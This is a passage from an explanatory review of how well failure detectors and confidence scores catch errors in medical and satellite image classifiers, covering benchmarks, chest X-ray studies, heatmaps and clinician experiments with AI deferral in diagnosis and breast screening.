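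A learned detector can also use the outputs of an ensemble. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) trains a small network, called a gate, on images kept out of the ensemble's training. The gate receives the ensemble's largest average probability and the entropy of the average output, and learns to predict whether the ensemble is wrong. A hospital sets a target accuracy for the accepted answers (99% in the tests) and a target referral rate (5%), and the software looks for the threshold that best balances the two.

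The second input, which Nguyen Hong and colleagues call "disagreement", is the entropy of an average and doesn't measure disagreement between networks. The two ultrasound scans above would give the gate identical inputs, although the three networks agreed about only one of them. When there are only two classes, the largest probability determines the entropy, so the second input adds no information. The gate can still learn that some confidence levels are less reliable than they look, provided the errors on the held-out images resemble those on later images.

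A second model can help only if it can learn something about the classifier's errors that the classifier's own score misses. Rabanser and Papernot explain that if no second model predicts the errors better than that score does, ranking the answers by the score is already close to the best possible.

### Small changes to the image

A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each class. An image near the border of its region, called the *decision boundary*, needs only a small change to receive another label. Yan and Weng use an image's distance to this boundary as a confidence score. They define the distance as the smallest amount by which each pixel must be allowed to change before the label can change.

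Finding the exact distance is impractical for a large network, so they estimate it. Their faster method calculates the direction that would most quickly reduce the classifier's support for its answer, takes a small step in that direction and measures how the logits change. Suppose the step narrows the gap between "benign" and "malignant" from 3 to 2.4, and the gap between "benign" and "normal" from 4 to 3.5. At those rates, the gaps would close after 5 and 8 steps, so the estimated distance is 5 steps.

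In one network, the median distance to the boundary was about five times as large for correct answers as for errors. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, increased both distances but did not help separate the two groups. Yan and Weng therefore devised *radius-aware training*. They train the network on slightly altered copies of the training images, making the right answer harder if the network classified the original correctly and easier if it did not. This is meant to push correct answers away from the boundary while leaving errors close to it. An error far from the boundary would still receive a high score.

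Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a simpler check. They made six altered copies of each image, using a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, blur, noise and compression. Their consistency score is:

C = ½S + ½(1 − D)

S is the share of copies that keep the original label, and D is the average change in the largest softmax probability. If five of the six copies keep the label and the probability changes by 0.06 on average, C is 0.89.

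On clean images, this score was worse at finding errors than the largest softmax probability for every family of networks tested. The paper explains why with a short proof. If an alteration moves the logits by a distance d, the label can change only if the original margin between the two largest logits was at most √2 × d. The original output already gives the margin, so the altered copies can add information only through d. But among clean images with similar margins, d was almost the same for right and wrong answers, separating them with an AUROC of only 0.515.

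The copies did help when something had distorted the confidence. On photographs with added noise, the consistency score found errors better than the margin did. Blurring was the most useful alteration because it removes some of the noise, so if it changes the answer, the noise had probably influenced that answer. But combining consistency with softmax confidence gave almost no benefit under noise unless the researchers trained the combination on labeled images with similar noise.

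Consistency also helped detect images that an attacker had altered to make a wrong answer look confident. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but then seldom changed the label.

Some of these scores need much more computing than others:

| Score | Extra preparation | Extra work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability, DOCTOR or margin | None | Almost none |
| Ensemble of five networks | Train four more networks | Four more runs |
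| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network was trained with dropout | Nine more runs, if ten are averaged |
| TrustScore | Store the features of the training images | Search the stored features |
| ConfidNet | Train a second network | Run the second network |
| Distance to the boundary, faster method | None | One backward calculation and one more run |
| Consistency under six changes | None | Six more runs |

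The consistency check took 8 to 15 times as long as a single run. That may be acceptable when processing a few hundred scans a day, but not on a satellite with a small computer.

### Checks on image quality

An image-quality check judges the image before anyone considers the classifier's answer. It can look for blur, poor lighting or missing parts, and in satellite images for cloud or failed sensor strips. One common test for blur calculates, for each pixel:

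L = brightness above + below + left + right − 4 × brightness of the pixel

L is near zero in smooth areas and strongly positive or negative at sharp edges. If L varies little across the image, the image is probably blurred. Other checks use a second classifier, trained on images that experts have marked as usable or unusable.

These checks can catch images on which the softmax score is misleading. In Kalita and Singh's tests with noisy photographs, the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy. A detector that measured the noise directly could refer such images however confident the network was. But a grainy photograph can pass the blur test, because noise also makes L vary more.

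A sharp, well-lit photograph of a melanoma will pass every quality check, even if the classifier labels it benign. A check may also reject a slightly blurred scan that the classifier gets right. A quality check can therefore supplement a confidence score but not replace it. A system that uses both refers an image if it fails either test, which catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. A learned quality check can also make errors without warning, as when PhiSat-1's classifier misclassified ice as cloud.

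### Why some errors escape every detector

Rabanser and Papernot compare real detectors with an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If a classifier is right on a share a of all images, the highest accuracy possible among its accepted answers at coverage c is:

best accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, or a / c if c > a

The gap is the difference between the accuracy of the answers an ideal detector would accept and the accuracy of those the actual detector accepts. In the first section's example, the classifier was right on 95% of images and the detector accepted 90% of its answers. An ideal detector accepting the same share would have accepted only correct answers, but 97.8% of the answers actually accepted were correct, so the gap was 2.2 percentage points.

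They prove that the gap measured in a test is, with high probability, no larger than the sum of several terms, which they group under five headings:

| Source of the gap | What it means | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The image doesn't determine the class | Better labels, if the doubt comes from labeling |
| Limits of the classifier | A better network would estimate the probabilities more accurately | A stronger network |
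| Ranking | Some doubtful answers score higher than safer ones | A better confidence score |
| Sampling | A finite test set gives an imprecise measurement | More test images |
| Training and shift | Training was imperfect, or the images have changed | Better training, or adapting the system to the new images |

A better confidence score directly reduces only the ranking term. The sum is an upper limit and the terms affect one another, so a developer can't use it to work out exactly how much each cause contributes to an observed gap.

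*Ambiguous images* limit what any score can do. In the earlier example of 100 lesions that look the same, 20 of them malignant, every lesion gets the same score, so the detector must refer all 100 or accept all 100, including the 20 missed cancers. The score can show that the group is risky, but not which patients have cancer.

*Shortcuts* can mislead every kind of score at once. Suppose that most training X-rays with a collapsed lung also show the drain used to treat it. A classifier may learn to look for the drain, and then confidently report a collapse in a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain. Other networks trained on the same images may have learned the same shortcut. The nearest training images also show drains and have the label "collapsed lung". A slight rotation or blur leaves the drain visible, and the image may be sharp. A second network trained to predict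 errors won't help unless its training images include enough patients with a drain and a healthy lung.

*Distribution shift* can mislead the classifier and the detector together. Kalita and Singh trained networks to sort retinal scans into four classes. Scans showing drusen, small deposits beneath the retina, made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognized only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers were as stable under small changes as its other answers. Adjusting the outputs for the new class frequencies raised the average share of drusen scans the networks recognized from 14% to 53%. This correction requires knowing the new frequencies or estimating them from unlabeled images, and estimated frequencies helped less in this test.

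Rabanser and Papernot also found that the gap widened as the test data differed more from the training data, including when they tested a cancer classifier on images from another hospital. A detector trained on past errors can have the same problem. Chapagai and colleagues combined two signals: how far a network's output was from its cut-off, and how much its outputs disagreed across altered copies of an X-ray. They chose the weight of each signal using data from 3,080 NIH patients. If errors at another hospital have different causes, the larger weight may be on the wrong signal.

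## How well do detectors catch errors in medical and satellite images?

In tests on medical images, failure detectors find errors much better than chance, but they still miss many. The simplest confidence score, the largest softmax probability, has been hard to beat. All the scores can become much less useful at a new hospital or when a disease takes an unfamiliar form. There is far less evidence for satellite images.

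Many of these tests report the AUROC for failures, which doesn't directly tell a hospital how many errors a detector would catch. A rough conversion is possible if we assume that the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong answers each follow a bell curve of the same width. If the threshold refers one in five correct answers, then:

share of errors caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC for failures) − 0.84)

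Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

| AUROC for failures | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.65 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.85 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 7% |

Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so these figures are approximate. But they show how a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 can miss nearly half the errors, even though that score sounds respectable.

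### Benchmarks of many scores

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six collections of medical images. Three collections contained 28-by-28-pixel images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs. The other three contained larger images: chest X-rays with or without signs of pneumonia, breast ultrasound scans, and retinal photographs with or without sight-threatening disease. The scores included the largest softmax probability, DOCTOR, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, TrustScore and ConfidNet.

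The AUROC for failures was above 0.75 on every collection, but no score consistently beat the largest softmax probability. The researchers got the same result when they repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs. With the threshold set to refer one in five correct answers, the detectors still missed a very high share of errors on most collections.

Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not consistently rank their errors better. On kidney cells, for example, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.2%. A hospital might still choose an ensemble because it would make fewer errors.

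These comparisons varied in precision. The retinal test set had 42,670 images, while the ultrasound test set was a fifth of a collection of only 780. The classifier was right on about 74% of the ultrasound test images, which left about 40 errors, too few to separate two scores of similar quality. Only the colon-tissue collection took its training and test images from different clinical centres, so the results mostly describe performance on images like those the classifiers were trained on.

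Jaeger and colleagues tested detectors on many more kinds of shift. Most of their images were everyday photographs, but one collection, Camelyon, contains magnified images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The table gives the AURC, the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, for five scores on Camelyon.

| Confidence score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
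| Largest softmax probability | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| The same, averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| ConfidNet | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| DeepGamblers | 0.4% | 21.8% |
| DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence | 3.4% | 28.2% |

DeepGamblers trains a classifier with an extra option to abstain, and treats a strong preference for that option as a sign of doubt. Its AURC was 60% lower than the softmax score's at familiar hospitals, but about 50% higher at the new hospital. A developer who had tested only at the familiar hospitals would have chosen one of the worst detectors for the new one.

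ConfidNet did slightly better than softmax at both, but much worse on photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, where its AURC was 14.3%, compared with 6.2% for softmax. Across the whole benchmark, none of the methods proposed in earlier papers beat the softmax score over a realistic range of shifts.

Changing the classifier sometimes helped more than changing the score. The softmax score's AURC at the new hospital fell from 14.3% to 6.3% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that the researchers had first trained on a large collection of photographs. But applying Monte Carlo dropout to the same transformer raised the AURC to 30.4%. On the animal photographs, the transformer did worse than the older type of network.

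Detectors designed for unfamiliar images did best only when the images were unrelated to the classifier's task. One of them measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, adjusted for the spread of the training features. This method was slightly better than softmax when a transformer trained on house numbers received pictures of other things. It was worse than softmax when the images showed familiar objects with blur, noise or other corruptions, with an AURC of 8.3% against 6.9% for softmax on one collection.

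Bungert and colleagues applied this approach to four biomedical tasks. They created shifts by corrupting images and by leaving a hospital, a laboratory batch, or particular forms of a disease out of the training data. The table shows the AURC of the largest softmax probability.

| Task | Familiar images | Corrupted images | New site or batch | New form of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | not tested |
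| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cells under a fluorescence microscope | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7% | 8.2% | not tested | 12.1% |

The skin-lesion system performed very well until it was tested on two types of lesion missing from its training data, a benign keratosis-like growth and actinic keratosis, which the test counted as malignant. About half of the answers it accepted were then wrong, averaged over all thresholds. Each new type belonged to one of the classifier's two classes, "benign" and "malignant", so it could in principle have labelled them all correctly. But some of the new benign lesions had the rough skin and irregular shapes of the malignant ones in its training data, and it labelled them malignant with high confidence.

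Averaging the softmax score over Monte Carlo dropout runs gave the best results overall, but the gains were small. For chest X-rays from new sites, the AURC fell from 23.1% to 22.1%. For skin lesions, the published figures are identical with and without dropout, which suggests that dropout did not change that network's outputs.

Other results depended on details that a hospital could hardly predict. DeVries and Taylor's score performed best when one skin clinic was the new site, but fell behind when a different clinic was. Dropout made chest X-ray results worse when the researchers darkened the images and better when they brightened them. A variant of DeepGamblers reduced the AURC for familiar lung nodules from 6.7% to 4.0% but raised it for corrupted ones from 8.2% to 9.0%. Bungert and colleagues concluded that such systems are not reliable enough for high-stakes clinical use.

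Softmax may compare well with rival scores partly because most of them use the same features, learned from the same training images. If those features don't separate an unusual melanoma from a harmless mole, a more elaborate calculation on them may not help. A score newer than the older benchmarks could still do better, but its developer would have to show the gain on several tasks and several kinds of shift.

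### Does a different measure change the ranking?

Traub and colleagues suspected that the AURC, the main measure in two of these benchmarks, favored the wrong detectors. Their replacement, AUGRC (the area under the *generalized* risk-coverage curve), averages silent errors as a share of all images. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then for a large test set:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC for failures) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

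The first term comes from imperfect ranking, and the second would remain even with perfect ranking. One network that Jaeger and colleagues trained on small photographs classified 94.35% of them correctly, and its AUROC for failures was 0.937. The terms are therefore 0.0033 and 0.0016, which give an AUGRC of 0.0049. Averaged over all levels of coverage, silent errors would make up about 0.5% of the images. A perfect detector would reduce this only to 0.16%, because the highest levels of coverage include some images that the classifier gets wrong.

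The formula guarantees that AUGRC falls whenever either the classifier's accuracy or the ranking improves and the other stays the same. AURC lacks this guarantee. In one comparison on the same photographs, DeepGamblers had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than an entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout, yet the entropy score had the better AURC. Four very confident errors, out of 446, caused the largest peaks in DeepGamblers' selective risk.

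Traub and colleagues examined the most confident errors of both methods and found that the images were ambiguous or mislabeled. In such cases the AURC may heavily penalize a detector for accepting a correct answer. This is also a concern for chest X-rays, because large collections often get their labels from software that can misread the written reports.

The researchers then compared 13 scores on six image collections from the earlier benchmark. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of the six collections. Chance differences between test images do not fully explain these changes, because the rankings stayed fairly stable when the researchers repeatedly resampled the test sets.

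No score consistently beat the largest softmax probability under AUGRC either, although Monte Carlo dropout improved it in most settings. On lymph-node tissue, DeepGamblers still did better than softmax at familiar hospitals, with an AUGRC of 0.3% against 0.8%, but worse at the new one, with 12.4% against 9.1%. The choice of measure therefore matters most when a developer is choosing between several good detectors, and it doesn't explain why so many detectors do badly after a shift.

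### Chest X-rays from three sites

The chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, from November 2026, tested detectors on two networks that were trained on NIH images and then applied to real images from other hospitals as well. One was an older convolutional network and the other a vision transformer. The 25,554 test X-rays came from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network decided whether each of up to twelve findings was present, which came to 303,768 decisions per network. About 262,000 of these were on NIH images, 5,760 on Stanford images and 36,000 on Hanoi images.

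The networks still ranked patients well by how likely they were to have a finding. The convolutional network's plain AUROC, averaged over eight shared findings, fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 over ten findings, probably because panels of radiologists had labeled those images more accurately.

The cut-offs for flagging a finding did not transfer to Stanford. The convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or about one of 121 cases, and its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136. The transformer found no oedema at Stanford, but its sensitivity for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) rose from 0.495 to 0.700. Moving every cut-off in the same direction would therefore not have corrected all of these changes.

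The distance between a network's output and its cut-off was the best general guide to errors. It detected false flags with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the network and the site. By the rough conversion above, a threshold that referred a fifth of the true flags would catch only about 33% to 44% of the false ones. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false flags by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site.

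These AUROCs are well below the 0.87 to 0.94 that Jaeger and colleagues measured for softmax on familiar images with their older type of network. But the tasks differ, because the X-ray figures cover only findings that the network had already flagged and leave out the many easy cases in which it correctly flagged nothing. Some flags counted as false at the NIH may also have been correct, because the labels there were less reliable.

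The same score worked better on the findings that the networks did not flag, where an error is a missed finding. Its AUROC for detecting these errors was between 0.70 and 0.84. For many of the missed findings, the network's output was just below the cut-off. Catching missed findings matters most for rule-out software.

The share of "not present" answers that were wrong also varied widely between sites. In Hanoi, 985 of the convolutional network's 34,828 "not present" answers were wrong (2.8%), compared with 595 of 5,280 at Stanford (11.3%). If a detector caught the same share of these errors at both sites, the share of "not present" answers that remained silent errors would still be about four times as large at Stanford.

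### Could a heatmap reveal the errors?

Many systems show a *saliency map*, a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Their makers hope a doctor will notice when a network has relied on the wrong part. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a computer could use these maps to detect errors without a doctor.

They used three methods. Grad-CAM combines the network's internal feature maps according to how strongly each one affects the answer. LIME hides parts of the image and measures how the output changes. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the pixels by comparing the image with others. The researchers reduced each map to one number, which they call *enrichment*:

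enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, enrichment is 1.5. A value of 1 means the heat is no more concentrated on the chest than if it were spread evenly.

The Grad-CAM maps often pointed to the wrong part of the chest. Radiologists had marked the location of 520 findings at Stanford. The hottest point of the map fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of the findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists chose a single point, it fell inside the marked area for 88.8%.

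Enrichment also detected errors poorly. At the NIH, its AUROC for failures on flagged findings was 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The one clear exception was the convolutional network in Hanoi, where enrichment reached 0.618, but the distance from the cut-off did better, at 0.685.

The researchers then trained a detector at the NIH on two confidence signals, with and without enrichment as a third. Their results rule out enrichment improving the AUROC for detecting failures by more than 0.011 at any site. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.023.

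That happened because the relation between the maps and the errors had reversed. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence signals, those whose maps showed more heat on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector had learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, flags with more heat on the chest were more often right. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

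Much of the reversal probably came from a different mix of findings. Some findings produce more concentrated maps than others, and the networks' error rates differ between findings. When the researchers looked at one finding at a time, enrichment was close to useless at both the NIH and Hanoi.

A mathematical link helps explain why the maps added so little. In the convolutional network, the final layer averages the feature maps over the image and then takes a weighted sum. If M(u,v) is the full map at position (u,v), before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, and the map has N positions, then:

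sum of M(u,v) over all positions = N × (z − b)

Here z is the network's raw score for the finding and b is a constant. The map is not an independent check, because it spreads over the image the same evidence that produced the score. Enrichment also depends on where the evidence lies, which the score doesn't reflect. But when a network gives a high score to a finding that isn't there, the misleading evidence usually lies in the chest too.

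Retraining the detector with labeled images from each new site did not clearly improve it for flagged findings. It did raise the AUROC for missed findings at Stanford, by 0.030 for one network and 0.052 for the other. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital with labeled local images would do better to use them to reset its cut-offs and confidence scores.

The experiment included only one way of summarizing a heatmap and no radiologists. A radiologist might notice that the heat lies on a pacemaker or a rib, which enrichment would count as part of the chest. But many of the false flags had heatmaps that looked as plausible as those of the true flags, so a plausible heatmap is no reason to trust an answer.

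### When the accepted cases look worse

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found that referring the doubtful cases in intensive care left the classifier with a harder set, although it should leave an easier one. The models predicted which of 25 conditions a patient had, using a chest X-ray, a series of measurements from the patient's records, or both. The detector referred the predictions with the highest entropy, which for a yes-or-no question are those closest to 50%.

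The table compares how well the models separated patients with a condition from those without it, among all patients and among the accepted ones. The figure for accepted patients is an average over many thresholds.

| Model | Plain AUROC, all patients | Plain AUROC, accepted patients |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| Both (MedFuse) | 0.739 | 0.705 |

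Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' confidence on some conditions, especially the less common ones, which was often low when the models were right and high when they were wrong. A detector that relied on this confidence would refer many correct answers for review and miss many of the errors.

But a lower AUROC among accepted patients doesn't necessarily mean that more of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and that a model's estimates are exactly right:

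| Model's estimate | Patients | Patients with the condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 100 | 43 | Refer |
| 3% | 900 | 27 | Answer "no" |

Without a detector, the model would answer "no" for everyone, because both estimates are below 50%, and 7% of its answers would be wrong. With the detector, only 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. The detector has worked, yet the plain AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.50, because all the accepted patients have the same estimate, so the model's estimates no longer distinguish between them.

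The same example raises a doubt about the explanation. Lechuga López and colleagues report that MedFuse's average calibration error was only 2.1% over all patients but 49% over the patients who had the condition. In the imaginary hospital, the error over patients with the condition would be 72%, even though every estimate is exactly right, because all 70 of them would wrongly get the answer "no", at an average confidence of 72%. A large error of this kind can therefore arise simply because a condition is uncommon. The finding is still a concern, since 27 patients in the example would receive a confident wrong answer.

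A different threshold would help these patients. If missing the condition were 100 times as bad as a referral, Chow's rule would be to refer anyone with a risk above 1%, which here means everyone. The entropy score instead gives a missed condition and a false alarm equal weight.

Training MedFuse to give more weight to patients with uncommon conditions raised its AUROC among accepted patients from 0.705 to 0.764. But the gains varied by condition and were seldom statistically significant, and calibration error over all patients rose from 2.1% to 4.9%. Temperature scaling left the AUROC at 0.705. All the patients came from one collection of records, with no test at a new hospital.

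### A large gain from a learned gate

Nguyen Hong and colleagues report a much better result for DEGRE, the small network that learns when an ensemble is likely to be wrong. On twelve datasets of MRI, X-ray and CT images, it reduced the AURC by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble. If gains this large were typical in hospitals, the conclusion drawn from the earlier benchmarks would no longer hold.

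An average of percentage reductions can be misleading because a percentage reduction can be large even when the original risk was small. Lowering the average selective risk from 0.3% to 0.1% counts as much in such an average as lowering it from 30% to 10%, although the second change would prevent far more errors.

DeepGamblers reduced the AURC by 60% on lymph-node tissue from familiar hospitals, but did worse than softmax on tissue from a new one. The gate could have the same weakness, because it learns from past errors and a new scanner may cause different ones. The most useful test would be to train the gate on images from some hospitals, then measure its selective risk at another without changing it.

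A test on everyday scans can also be very different from one on a public collection. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* used scans from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where software already outlines the liver. A search for liver studies from the second half of 2024 returned 17,911 scans from 919 patients. The researchers kept 1,890 of these, after removing scans that did not name the liver, had the wrong orientation, were unsuitable for diagnosis or showed only part of the organ. A detector in daily use would also have to handle the other 16,000 or so, unless they were removed first.

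### Satellite images

None of the three benchmarks included satellite or aerial images. The closest were photographs of wild animals, which are used to monitor nature but are taken from the ground. The softmax score's AURC on these photographs rose only from 6.2% to 7.0% when they came from new locations. The increase could be larger for satellite images, since the vegetation, buildings and cloud cover can all change at once in a new region.

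Research on satellite images has often tested whether a detector recognizes unfamiliar scenes, as Ekim and colleagues did by removing a land-cover class from training. Such a test doesn't measure whether the detector catches mistakes on familiar classes, such as labeling a pasture as cropland. It also can't show whether the detector would flag correctly classified scenes from a new region for review.

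Fumera, Roli and Giacinto tested error detection itself when they compared reject thresholds on remote-sensing images from several sensors. They published in 2000, long before today's large neural networks, so an agency can't use their results to judge how well a current detector would work. The count of separate water patches, from the recent study of 19 floods, is used to judge a whole map and doesn't show which pixels are wrong.

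A more direct test would run a fixed classifier on a region outside its training data, compare each prediction with a reliable label, and measure the AUROC for detecting failures and the selective risk. Reliable labels would be the hardest part to obtain, since a second map used as the reference may share the classifier's errors.

The number of pixels would also make the test look more precise than it was. A single flood map can contain millions of pixels, but one mountain shadow may cause thousands of errors together. A detector that recognized the shadow would seem to have caught them all separately, though it had handled only one difficult case. As evidence of how a detector will do on the next flood, the 19 floods are therefore closer to 19 independent trials than to millions.

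## What happens to the cases that are handed back?

Referring a doubtful case helps the patient only if the person who receives it makes a better decision than the classifier would have. The cost table for Chow's rule assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. They do, and telling them that a classifier has withheld its answer can change which mistakes they make.

### An experiment with 259 clinicians

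*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how clinicians respond when an AI withholds its answer. The 259 participants were doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners from hospitals in nine US states. They had to identify the cause of acute respiratory failure, or severe shortness of breath, in hospital patients. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The 45 cases came from real patients, and each included a chest X-ray, a medical history and laboratory results. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the true diagnoses.

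An AI model made 135 predictions by scoring every patient for each of the three conditions. The researchers hand-picked 28 that were mostly wrong, with an average accuracy of 10%, instead of using a real failure detector. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a referral, not how well a detector finds errors.

Every clinician first judged three patients without AI and then six with it. A random 125 of them saw all the model's predictions, including the bad ones. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced only the 28 bad predictions. Before going on, this group had to pass a short test by confirming that the message could appear whether or not the model had predicted the condition, and that they should judge for themselves.

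The table covers only the conditions for which the model's prediction was bad.

| Measure | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Bad prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, among patients without it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without it | 38% | 53% | 40% |

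Withholding the bad predictions restored most of the accuracy lost in diagnosis and just under half of that lost in treatment. Overtreatment fell almost to its level without AI. But clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses than they had without AI (46% compared with 39%) and left out 35% more needed treatments. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

The comparison with "no AI" is also less reliable than the comparison between the two AI groups, because all the clinicians did the cases without AI first, and tiredness or practice may have affected their later results. Missed diagnoses were about equally common in the two randomly assigned AI groups, but false diagnoses were half as common in the group that did not see the model's bad predictions. A hospital that already shows its doctors every prediction would therefore probably benefit from hiding the doubtful ones.

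A hospital with no AI has to weigh the extra misses against the help clinicians get from the predictions they do see. On the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right, clinicians' accuracy rose from 80% without AI to about 86% with it. Weighted by the number of predictions in each set, overall accuracy is roughly 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the bad ones withheld.

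Jabbour and colleagues suggest several reasons for the extra misses. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had passed the test. Or the conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily than the one without. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, and some research links slow, analytic thinking to more diagnostic errors. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations are correct. The first two would matter less for a classifier that gives one answer per image, because no other predictions would draw the doctor's attention.

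Bad predictions reduced accuracy more among clinicians with less medical training. The accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners fell from 72% to 51% when they saw a bad prediction, and was 66% when the model withheld it. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% when they saw a bad prediction, and was 63% when the model withheld it. These results come from an online survey, and clinicians might respond differently when caring for real patients or after proper training on the tool.

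### Why simulations mislead

Researchers often estimate the benefit of referral without running an experiment. They take a classifier's answers and clinicians' past decisions on the same cases, keep the classifier's answer where its confidence is high, and use the clinician's decision everywhere else. This assumes that clinicians decide referred cases the same way they would have without the AI.

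The experiment suggests that such a simulation would predict the total number of errors almost exactly, but with too few missed diagnoses and too many false ones. For 100 patients who have a withheld condition and 100 who don't, a simulation based on the clinicians' performance without AI would predict 39 missed diagnoses and 27 false ones, or 66 errors. The rates observed with the deferral message imply 46 missed and 21 false, or 67 errors. If a missed diagnosis were ten times as bad as a false one, the actual harm would be about 15% greater than predicted.

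Some calculations treat the reviewer as infallible. The detector in the first section's example referred 1,000 of 10,000 images, and the classifier had got 300 of those 1,000 wrong. With perfect reviewers, only the 200 silent errors would remain out of the original 500. But the clinicians in the experiment were right 64% of the time when the model withheld a bad prediction, and 80% of the time when working unaided on the conditions it mostly got right. Reviewers with the same accuracy would leave 108 of the 300 errors uncorrected and turn 140 of the 700 correct answers into wrong ones. The total would be 448 errors, only slightly fewer than the 500 without a detector.

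Respiratory failure is hard to diagnose, and reviewers of other images may do much better. But the calculation shows why false alarms can do more than waste time. If the reviewer is less accurate than the classifier on the wrongly flagged images, each false alarm may lead the reviewer to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Breast screening in simulation

The largest body of evidence on sharing work between AI and radiologists comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either one is suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most women screened have no cancer, so software that could reliably decide the easy cases would save radiologists a lot of reading.

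Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a method called *decision referral*. The software gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks, and two thresholds divide the scores:

- below the lower threshold, the software classes the examination as normal;
- above the upper threshold, it classes the examination as suspicious;
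- between the two, a radiologist decides without seeing the software's opinion.

The researchers simulated this on examinations from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data. The table shows their main setting and two others.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared | Examinations correctly cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
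| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, AI clears more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, AI clears fewer and flags more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was worse than a radiologist overall, but the two combined did better than either alone. This was possible because the software performed better on the cases it classified with high confidence, where its plain AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.951 on all the examinations.

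The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the software and read the remaining cases as they had in the past. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that it left out any interaction between people and AI. The only cancers in the test set were those that the original double reading had found, so the simulation couldn't show what would happen to cancers that both radiologists had missed. Vara, the company that developed the software, funded the work.

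### Decision referral in German clinics

Twelve German screening sites used a later version of the same software in a study called PRAIM. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the results for 461,818 women. Unlike in the simulation, radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologists' reading list. For the most suspicious, it showed an alert, called the "safety net", only if the radiologist had judged the examination clear. It gave no assessment of the rest, about 39% of the examinations in the AI group.

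With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI, slightly fewer than the 38.3 without it. Much of the increase in cancers found was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become dangerous. Finding more of these cases can prevent invasive cancers but can also lead to needless treatment.

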